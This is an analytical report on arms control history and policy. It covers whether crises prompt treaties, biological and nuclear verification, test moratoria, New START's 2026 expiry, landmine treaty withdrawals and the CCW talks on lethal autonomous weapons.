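The looser definition can also count agreements that followed a shock only by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that shocks big enough to cite occur at random, once every four years on average. An agreement unrelated to any of them would still have a 71 per cent chance of following one within five years, but only a 22 per cent chance of following one within a year. The five months between Chernobyl and the notification convention are therefore much better evidence of a causal link than the 53 months between Starfish Prime and the Outer Space Treaty.

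When a reform comes long after a crisis, the case that the crisis led to it has to rest on what officials did in between. Such evidence exists for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Within weeks of China's nuclear test in October 1964, President Johnson appointed a committee chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, who had left government. In January 1965 the committee urged a much stronger effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

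The Antarctic, space, seabed and laser agreements are enough to refute the claim that states accept binding limits on weapons only after harm. Because these cases were selected, not drawn at random, they cannot show how often states accept such limits earlier.

No major power in the listed cases gave up something it valued highly before anyone had been harmed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention did require major powers to give something up, and both came after harm and years of talks, but these are only two cases. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't fit well as reform either before or after a crisis, because the United States renounced its biological weapons in November 1969, 29 years after the plague attacks in China and without a new biological attack to prompt it.

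Acting early does not guarantee success either. In a review of historical cases summarised by Scharre and Lamberth, the legal scholar Sean Watts found that weapons already integrated into military operations tend to be hard to regulate. That favours acting early, but he also found that governments tried to regulate some novel weapons and resisted limits on others.

### What studies of timing can show

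The Secure World Foundation commissioned Bennett's study, which covers ten treaties he chose from 35 he had identified. He reports only one exception, the laser protocol, to the rule that treaties respond to a destructive event or an upheaval in the balance of security. The Antarctic and Seabed treaties also look like exceptions, unless general fear of nuclear war counts as an imminent threat, in which case hardly any treaty since 1945 could be an exception.

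His dates for the first known suggestion of each treaty are more informative than the label "reactive". In nine of his ten cases, the treaty was adopted roughly five years or more after it was first suggested, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than forty. The tenth is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which he says nobody suggested before 1963. But Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, had called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, a month after the Bikini fallout. A few other dates in the study contradict one another, so they are best treated as approximate.

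Bennett also observes that states adopted most of these treaties in periods of stability and relative peace. This observation and his finding that treaties are reactive can both be true if a shock motivates states to seek a treaty and they get the opportunity to conclude it when conditions are calmer. Iraq's gas attacks, for example, motivated states to seek the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the end of the Cold War gave them the opportunity to conclude it. Some shocks end talks. Bennett's interviewees said that the United States and the Soviet Union dropped their discussions of an anti-satellite ban because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though the difficulty of proving that the American Space Shuttle was harmless may have mattered as much.

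Wan and colleagues think strong verification is possible only when both sides trust each other and feel highly vulnerable. Bennett's interviewees considered trust helpful but not essential, because rivals join treaties out of self-interest. Wan and colleagues rely on counts of agreements by decade, which can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure trust.

All of this evidence has a selection problem. Bennett wanted to include attempts that had failed completely, but his interviewees, most of them from Western countries, could not identify them precisely enough for him to study, though they agreed that there must have been plenty. The dataset behind Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* would help, because it covers every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, including those that never entered into force. But even a complete list of proposals leaves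 out crises that led to no proposals. Measuring how often crises lead to reform would require a list of crises compiled without regard to what followed.

Schwab's comparison of treaty "triggers", from the same Uppsala research sprint as the work of Wan and colleagues, does not fill this gap. The word appears to mean whatever sets a treaty's own procedures in motion, such as a request for an inspection. Schwab treats triggers as one dimension of treaty design, and another team at the sprint, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), used "trigger automaticity" as one of six components in a score for the intensity of a treaty's verification. Schwab's sample also starts in 1963 and covers only nuclear, chemical and biological agreements that include the United States, Russia or China. The comparison may help to explain how quickly inspectors can act once a treaty exists, rather than when states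 agree to have inspectors.

### Two shocks and no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, though its members have had several reasons to create one. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check that claim. In 1986, its members agreed to share some information about their laboratories voluntarily. Russia did not admit the outbreak's military origin until 1992.

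In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. It would also have created a permanent organisation to investigate suspected violations. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. On 25 July the United States rejected it. American officials argued that the inspections would expose their country's biodefence research and its companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheat, because weapons work can look like ordinary biology. Wan and colleagues blame "major powers" for blocking the protocol. Several governments did object to parts of the draft, but the American rejection ended the talks.

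Eight weeks later someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The convention's members met in Geneva that November for a long-scheduled review conference. They had a recent attack to respond to, a forum and a nearly finished text, which is close to what advocates of prepared texts hope for. On the last day the United States proposed disbanding the negotiating group, and the members suspended the conference for a year.

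The remedy was not well suited to the attack. Early suspicion fell on al-Qaeda and Iraq, but the FBI eventually concluded that a US Army scientist, Bruce Ivins, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence could not prove the case by itself. Inspectors checking on governments would probably not have stopped one employee from taking a small quantity of spores from his own workplace. After the letters, the US Congress addressed that danger with stricter rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens, but those rules applied only in the United States.

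COVID-19 killed far more people than any biological weapon has. In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to discuss, among other things, compliance and verification, and they added one post to the convention's three-person support unit. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500 staff. In September 2025 President Trump cited the pandemic when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using AI for verification, but the convention still has no inspectorate.

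It may be unfair to count this as a failure to learn. Few governments believed the virus was a weapon, and the natural place to respond was the World Health Organization, where they amended the health regulations and adopted the Pandemic Agreement. But the suspicion that the virus had escaped from a laboratory could have led to binding international rules on laboratory safety, and it has not.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

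The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 led to stronger inspections. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspectors, but they checked only the nuclear material and sites that Iraq declared. After the Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights in Iraq, and by that summer they had uncovered a large effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had routinely visited for years.

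In early 1992 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites in special cases. Existing agreements already allowed this, but the agency had hardly used the power. North Korea refused such a demand in 1993. The agency's staff then worked out which improvements needed new legal authority. A committee of member states negotiated them from July 1996, and the board approved them as the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997.

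A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may show traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran, which signed it in 2003, has never ratified it.

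Six years was slow, given that the shock had an obvious cause and a capable institution was ready to respond. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened their export guidelines within a year of the same discovery. This is roughly the expected difference, since the group could revise its own guidelines while the agency needed new legal rights inside its members' territory.

### The Khan network and resolution 1540

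The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and raised the question of what terrorists might do with a nuclear or biological weapon. Seventeen days later the Security Council adopted resolution 1373, which required all states to stop the financing of terrorism. Its drafters took many of the duties from a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified. The resolution did little more than express concern about weapons of mass destruction, for which no such text existed.

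In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to require every state to outlaw the spread of these weapons. A few weeks later, German and Italian authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges. The parts came from a network run by A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. In February 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television to passing nuclear technology abroad. The network had used a factory in Malaysia and middlemen in Dubai. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only states, so private dealers could do much of this business without breaking local laws.

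All fifteen members of the Security Council, including Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It obliges every state to make it a crime for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard the materials for them and to control exports. The resolution bound all UN members at once, including those that had never joined the treaties on these weapons, because no parliament had to ratify it.

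The Council's speed had drawbacks, and many governments outside it complained that it was legislating for the whole world. China had a reference to intercepting ships removed from the draft. A committee collects reports on what states have done, but it has no inspectors, and poorer countries have often lacked the staff to write the laws, let alone enforce them. The proposal came before Khan's public exposure, so the scandal seems to have sped up a plan that the attacks of 2001 had already suggested.

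### What the productive crises had in common

The conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues drew from three other crises included a clear cause, harm shared by the powerful and an existing forum. With a prepared text added, they apply to these four cases as follows:

| Crisis | Clear cause at the time | Shared by major powers | Existing forum | Prepared text | New binding rules on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
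| Iraq's programme, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| September 2001 and the Khan network | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No | Mainly the United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| COVID-19 | No | Yes | Yes | Only the abandoned draft | No |

An existing forum may be necessary for reform, but all four cases had one, so it does not explain the differences between them. A prepared text predicts reform less reliably than its supporters hope. The most complete draft was available after the anthrax letters, and governments did not use it. Drafts do seem to save time once governments want to act, as they did after Chernobyl, but a draft that a major power has just rejected is of little use.

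Whether the cause of a crisis was clear matches whether reform followed in all four cases, and in Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk too. This is plausible because governments that dispute what happened can hardly agree on how to prevent it. But four coin tosses would match the four outcomes one time in sixteen, so anyone who tries enough explanations will find one that fits.

The reforms also differed in who had to change. The nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to accept the full Additional Protocol, and each has negotiated a version that protects its military sites. Under Resolution 1540, it was mostly other countries that had to adopt new controls, because the United States already had them. Washington pushed for both measures, whose burden fell largely on others. The 2001 draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have brought inspectors into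 American laboratories and companies, and neither the anthrax letters nor the pandemic made Washington more willing to accept that.

A shock may still persuade a powerful state to make concessions of its own. In May 1991, the United States dropped its demand to keep part of its chemical stockpile and gave up the right it had long claimed to retaliate with chemical weapons. This came ten weeks after the Gulf War, in which its troops had expected to face Iraqi gas.

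## How informal agreements and treaties held under strain

Governments have several times agreed to nearly the same restraint both informally and by treaty. Comparing these pairs is a fairer test of whether legal form matters than comparing an informal group of exporting countries with a chemical weapons ban, because each pair covers the same weapon and often the same governments. Nuclear testing has the longest record of such pairs.

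### Two pauses in nuclear testing

The informal moratorium of 1958 had weakened long before the Soviet Union ended it in 1961. Soviet scientists set off two explosions in early November 1958, just after the test-ban talks opened. On 29 December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960, and Moscow later cited this as a reason to resume its own tests. When Khrushchev told his scientists in July 1961 to prepare a new series, he was in a bitter dispute with the West over Berlin and had no treaty to withdraw from. The series included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded.

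That pause lasted 34 months, and the present one has lasted more than ten times as long. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, according to the Romanian news report *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* (Digi24). The United States stopped testing in 1992 and China in July 1996. None of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises has openly tested since then, although India, Pakistan and North Korea have.

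The five powers had less need to test by the 1990s. As Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes, governments had carried out more than 2,000 explosions, and weapons laboratories were learning to check old warheads with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also supports the pause, though it has not entered into force. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's explainer *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* counts 188 states that have signed the treaty and 179 that have ratified it. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and only 35 have. Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

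More than 90 per cent of the 337 facilities planned for the treaty's monitoring network are already running, and the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But members cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force.

Signatories also have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In 2016 the five powers said that a nuclear test would defeat it, and the Security Council noted their statement in resolution 2310 (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). But under the usual rule of treaty law, the duty lapses once a signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, so American lawyers could argue that the duty no longer applies, although Washington has never formally withdrawn its signature. Andersson Sundén and colleagues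 recall that President Trump did announce the withdrawal of the American signature from another agreement, the Arms Trade Treaty, in 2019.

An earlier limit on testing shows that states can keep to an unratified treaty for a long time. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding it. Many seismologists thought the administration had overestimated Soviet explosions because it misjudged how well the rock carried the shock. The two governments eventually let each other's experts measure a test on site, then ratified the treaty.

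### Testing policy in late 2026

A similar argument now threatens the wider moratorium. In October 2025 Trump ordered what he called the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not this department, tests warheads, using many methods that involve no nuclear explosion. Later statements by senior officials did not clarify which kind of test Trump meant. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

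The administration claims that China and Russia are already cheating. It says China set off a nuclear explosion equivalent to 10 tons of TNT in June 2020 and Russia has carried out secret tests. Both countries deny it, and specialists dispute the claim about Russia. The Hiroshima bomb was about 1,500 times as powerful as a 10-ton explosion, and the monitoring network was not designed to detect explosions that small.

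Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that in October the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". But the United States also supports talks on measures to build confidence in the testing moratorium, possibly including mutual visits to test sites. CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied it. Agreed visits could partly replace the on-site inspections that the treaty would provide if it were in force. The United States is one of the states keeping the treaty from entering into force, which weakens its complaint that the treaty is unverifiable.

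If one major power tests a nuclear weapon, others will probably follow. Russia has said it would respond in kind, and Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban treaty's preparatory organisation, warns of a "domino effect" in Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. RSIS suggests the five powers jointly renew their moratorium and promise not to be the first to resume testing. Such a promise would make it harder to present a first test as a response to someone else's, though it would not stop a government determined to test.

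### Missiles with inspectors, warheads without

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under mutual inspection. That autumn Bush and Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw tactical nuclear weapons, but without verification, and nobody outside Russia can give a comparable figure for the weapons withdrawn.

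Estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 13,000 warheads to more than 20,000. American estimates of Russia's current stockpile are mostly between 1,000 and 2,000. Even a fall from 13,000 to 2,000 would be a cut of more than four fifths, although many of the warheads were old and Russia would probably have retired them anyway. But an American official said in 2004 that Russia had not fully kept Gorbachev's promises on weapons for ground forces. Russian diplomats replied that the promises were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. In 2020 the State Department concluded that Russia was still not keeping all of them.

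Both sides have since moved away from the 1991 arrangement. Russia announced in 2023 that it was placing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, three decades after withdrawing the last ones from there. The US Congress is funding a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, a type of weapon that Bush had removed from them. Neither government had to give the other notice or an explanation.

The INF Treaty was binding, but it did not last either. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to the United States, Russia was flight-testing a banned cruise missile by 2008, and Washington made the charge public in 2014. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres and accused the United States of breaches of its own. The United States gave six months' notice and left the treaty in August 2019. Continuing the inspections after 2001 might have discouraged the violation, but inspectors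 had visited only listed sites and might have missed it.

By 2019 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty no longer suited either side. China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of the missiles that the United States and Russia had promised to give up. After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did. In August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound by this promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. The treaty lasted 31 years and the Russian moratorium six, but the moratorium was much harder to sustain because both governments were already developing the missiles when it began.

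### A promise kept and a treaty broken

With biological weapons, a unilateral promise held better than a binding treaty, contrary to what advocates of such treaties would expect. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years, even though nobody could carry out inspections. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, became one of its three official depositaries and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme.

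Around 1973, the year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons and built a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, ordered the programme closed in 1992 and agreed with Britain and the United States on visits to suspect sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s because Russia would not open its military laboratories. The US State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

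The United States did not fully keep its promise. In 1975 a Senate inquiry found that CIA scientists had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's orders. But the violation was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, and it came to light because the Senate could investigate the CIA.

Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons added little to what nuclear weapons could do, while cheap biological weapons held by others would threaten the United States. Soviet planners disagreed. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention had no inspectors to correct that belief, so the lack of verification may have encouraged the Soviet violation as well as hidden it. A government that expected its rivals to comply would also have had a motive to cheat,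 since it would be the only one with the weapon.

### New START and the voluntary ceiling

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit the other side's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Satellite images show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carries.

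New START had lost much of its strength before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, and the exchange of data ended too. Russia said it would keep to the limits, so for its last three years the treaty was still binding but worked much like an informal agreement. The State Department later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024.

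On 22 September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters two weeks later that it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement. Internazionale's *Russia says it won’t breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026), a Reuters report, says Trump declined the offer, but an Associated Press story in a newsletter from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says Washington did not reply. On the day the treaty expired, Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. His administration wants China to take part.

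Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. The moratorium is one-sided, and neither government can now check the other's warheads. The former American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller had told the Senate on 3 February that observing the limits informally could still be useful. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that she feared Russia would quickly load stored warheads onto its missiles while the United States was trying to respond to China.

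The United States has prepared to go above the old limits but is not known to have done so. In February its air force said that, if ordered, it could put several warheads on each land-based missile and make all its B-52 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons again. Congress had already set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between Moscow and Washington to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. But Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* says the two were left without even a tacit understanding. In August, when the six months would have ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source who said there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in further initiatives.

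On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the leaders' statement set out no steps towards limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the statement gave no timetable for the dialogue. In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China.

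The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China might promise to stay within New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably remain below the limit even if it filled all its launchers, so the promise would require little of Beijing. Launchers are also much easier to watch from space than warheads, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union kept to SALT II's launcher limits for several years without ratifying the treaty. But a limit on launchers would let the United States and Russia add warheads to the missiles they already have, which is the build-up that Gottemoeller fears.

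### Leaving the landmine ban

The governments that recently left the landmine treaty had clearly complied with it. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided they might need mines to slow a Russian attack. All five border Russia, which had never joined the treaty. Their parliaments debated leaving in public, and the withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

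The treaty gave other members six months to object, and many did, but they had nothing to offer that would make the five feel safer. The notice period mainly prevented surprise.

Like the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the landmine treaty does not release a member that is at war, so Ukraine could not simply withdraw. Instead, it told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members rejected the step as unlawful. The drafters had written the rule against withdrawing during a war for exactly this case, but it seems not to have changed what Ukraine's army did.

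### What the statistics add

In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the largest attempt to measure whether treaties work. They gathered 224 studies that estimated treaties' effects in any field, and pooled the results of the 82 with the strongest methods. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make treaties in those other fields work better.

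This result suggests that legal force alone may not change behaviour. It also casts doubt on relying on inspections, since inspectors can report a violation but cannot punish it. However, it is weaker evidence about arms control than it appears, because research on treaties deals much more with trade, human rights and the environment than with weapons. An average across many treaties can also hide a few that worked very well. Most of the studies compare states that joined a treaty with states that did not, which cannot show whether an informal agreement would have done better or worse.

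In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied a single security treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found a more favourable result. Its members seek nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but this may be only because states that never wanted the bomb were the most willing to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore estimated each state's general attitude to treaties from the agreements it had joined, and controlled for it when comparing members with non-members. Membership was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons.

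The method improves on a plain comparison, but it can only correct for motives that show up in a state's other treaty choices. A government might secretly want a bomb even if it likes treaties, or have no interest in one despite disliking treaties in general. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also came with IAEA inspections and, later, export controls, so its measured effect is not due to its legal form alone.

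### Checks, interest and form

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was informal but had strong inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that its negotiators made it a political commitment so that they could avoid a vote in the US Senate. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Trump took the United States out in May 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

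| Restraint | Form | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing pause, 1958–61 | Informal | Remote sensors, weak for small underground tests | Soviet Union openly resumed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Treaty | Remote sensors | Kept by its three original members |
| Testing pause since 1996 | Informal, with a treaty not in force | Remote sensors, weak for tiny explosions | No open tests by the five powers; secret ones alleged |
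| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Informal | None | Kept, apart from a small CIA store |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty | None | Large secret Soviet violation |
| INF Treaty until 2001 | Treaty | Inspectors | Kept |
| INF Treaty after 2001 | Treaty | Satellites and intelligence | Alleged secret Russian violation, then open American exit |
| Tactical weapons, 1991 | Informal | None | Mostly withdrawn; full compliance disputed |
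| Iran deal, 2015 | Informal | Inspectors | Open American exit after three years |
| Landmine ban | Treaty | Members' own reports | Five open exits |

Both treaties and informal agreements appear among the successes and the failures. Whether outsiders could check compliance explains the cases better than legal form does, but it mostly explains how an agreement failed, not whether it did. The serious charges of secret cheating all concern places that outsiders could not inspect properly. Where outsiders could inspect, governments that wanted to leave did so openly. Members also left the landmine treaty openly, although it has no inspectors, but they were democracies whose parliaments had to vote on leaving.

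In every open exit, a government had decided that it no longer wanted the restraint. Inferring lost interest from the exit itself would make this true by definition, so a fair test needs evidence from before the decision, such as money for a banned weapon or preparations at a test site. Some of that evidence exists. The Soviet Union prepared its tests for weeks before it announced them in 1961, and Congress paid for the submarine tubes before New START expired. Historians could test whether interest predicts survival by collecting such evidence for agreements that survived as well as for those that collapsed.

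Legal form affects how much warning other parties get. The American exit from the Iran deal required no notice, whereas treaties usually require some. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calculates from an earlier study of 86 international agreements that a four-month notice period would be at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements required longer notice. He also examined the exit terms of major arms control and environmental treaties. These terms mostly cover a single member leaving, and he found none that specified in advance when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose.

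The table cannot isolate the effect of form, because states choose between a treaty and an informal agreement partly by how hard the problem is. Imagine 100 agreements in which form makes no difference. Fifty deal with easy problems and have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and fifty deal with hard ones and have a 40 per cent chance. If governments write treaties for forty of the hard problems and ten of the easy ones, and handle the rest informally, half of the treaties should survive, compared with 80 per cent of the informal agreements. If governments instead save treaties for problems they expect to solve, and the split is reversed, 80 per cent of the treaties should survive, compared with half of the informal agreements.

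Governments use both informal agreements and treaties, but easy cases can make either look more effective than it is. In 1991 George H. W. Bush acted informally on weapons that neither side valued much, and the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The most useful cases for comparison are those in which something other than the weapon decided the form. The Iran deal, for example, was informal because a treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A ratified treaty might have been politically harder for Trump to leave in 2018, but he left the INF Treaty in 2019.

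## Autonomous weapons as a test of early rule-making

Governments began discussing limits on lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, years before the armies fighting in Ukraine had drones that could use AI to finish an attack. They still disagree over whether those limits should be binding. The talks are therefore relevant to the disputes over both the timing and the legal form of rules. They also show what a consensus forum can do, because all 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) must accept any decision.

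A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone whose operator selects and attacks targets by remote control is not autonomous, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for enemy radars and crashes into them, is more than thirty years old. The talks began early for the AI weapons that worry campaigners most, but other autonomous weapons were already in service by then.

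### Thirteen years of talks

The members first held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, described in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, which have no legal force and do not ban anything. They include that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

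The group can work only under a mandate that the members renew by consensus. Over the years they have asked it for more:

| Agreed in | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the questions the technology raises |
| 2016 | Continue in a formal expert group |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and possible measures, for ten days in 2022 |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026 |
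| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal form |

The 2021 mandate was a defeat for the countries that had called for new international law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 of them. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct, which few other countries supported. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) called the result a missed opportunity, as it did again five years later.

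The 2023 mandate called for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this "a carefully crafted formula". The wording let opponents of a treaty help write the text without conceding that it would become a treaty.

Also in 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, and he repeated the call that October with the president of the Red Cross. They asked governments to finish negotiations by 2026, though some press reports describe that year as the deadline for starting them.

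The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, added pressure through yearly resolutions. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, 164 states voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. Support changed little as the requests became more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked for a report on governments' views, and the 2025 resolution urged the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 resolution, as the Red Cross describes it, called on states to negotiate an instrument. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but voted against the 2025 resolution.

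Support for negotiating grew quickly inside the convention. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

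The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a summary of the agreed elements that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave at a preparatory meeting a few days later. The elements define the weapons, affirm that the laws of war apply and set out related prohibitions. They also require control and human judgement where the law demands it, and include measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The group recommended that the members endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue.

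The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. The definition excludes attacks on a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen. It covers a weapon if they give it only a category of target and the weapon selects which objects to attack. A drone sent against three tanks its operator has chosen would therefore probably fall outside the definition, while one sent to find and attack any tank in a valley would fall inside it.

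Reaching this definition was an achievement, since the United States said that agreement on one had "long eluded" the group. In 2025 Austria had warned that a poor definition, adopted only to reach consensus, could damage the discussions for decades (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

Requiring consensus weakened the rest of the text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, stated that nothing was agreed until everything was, so any government could reopen a paragraph at the end. Austria complained that a few delegations had done so and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The news agency RBC-Ukraine says the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours making changes and removed a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike.

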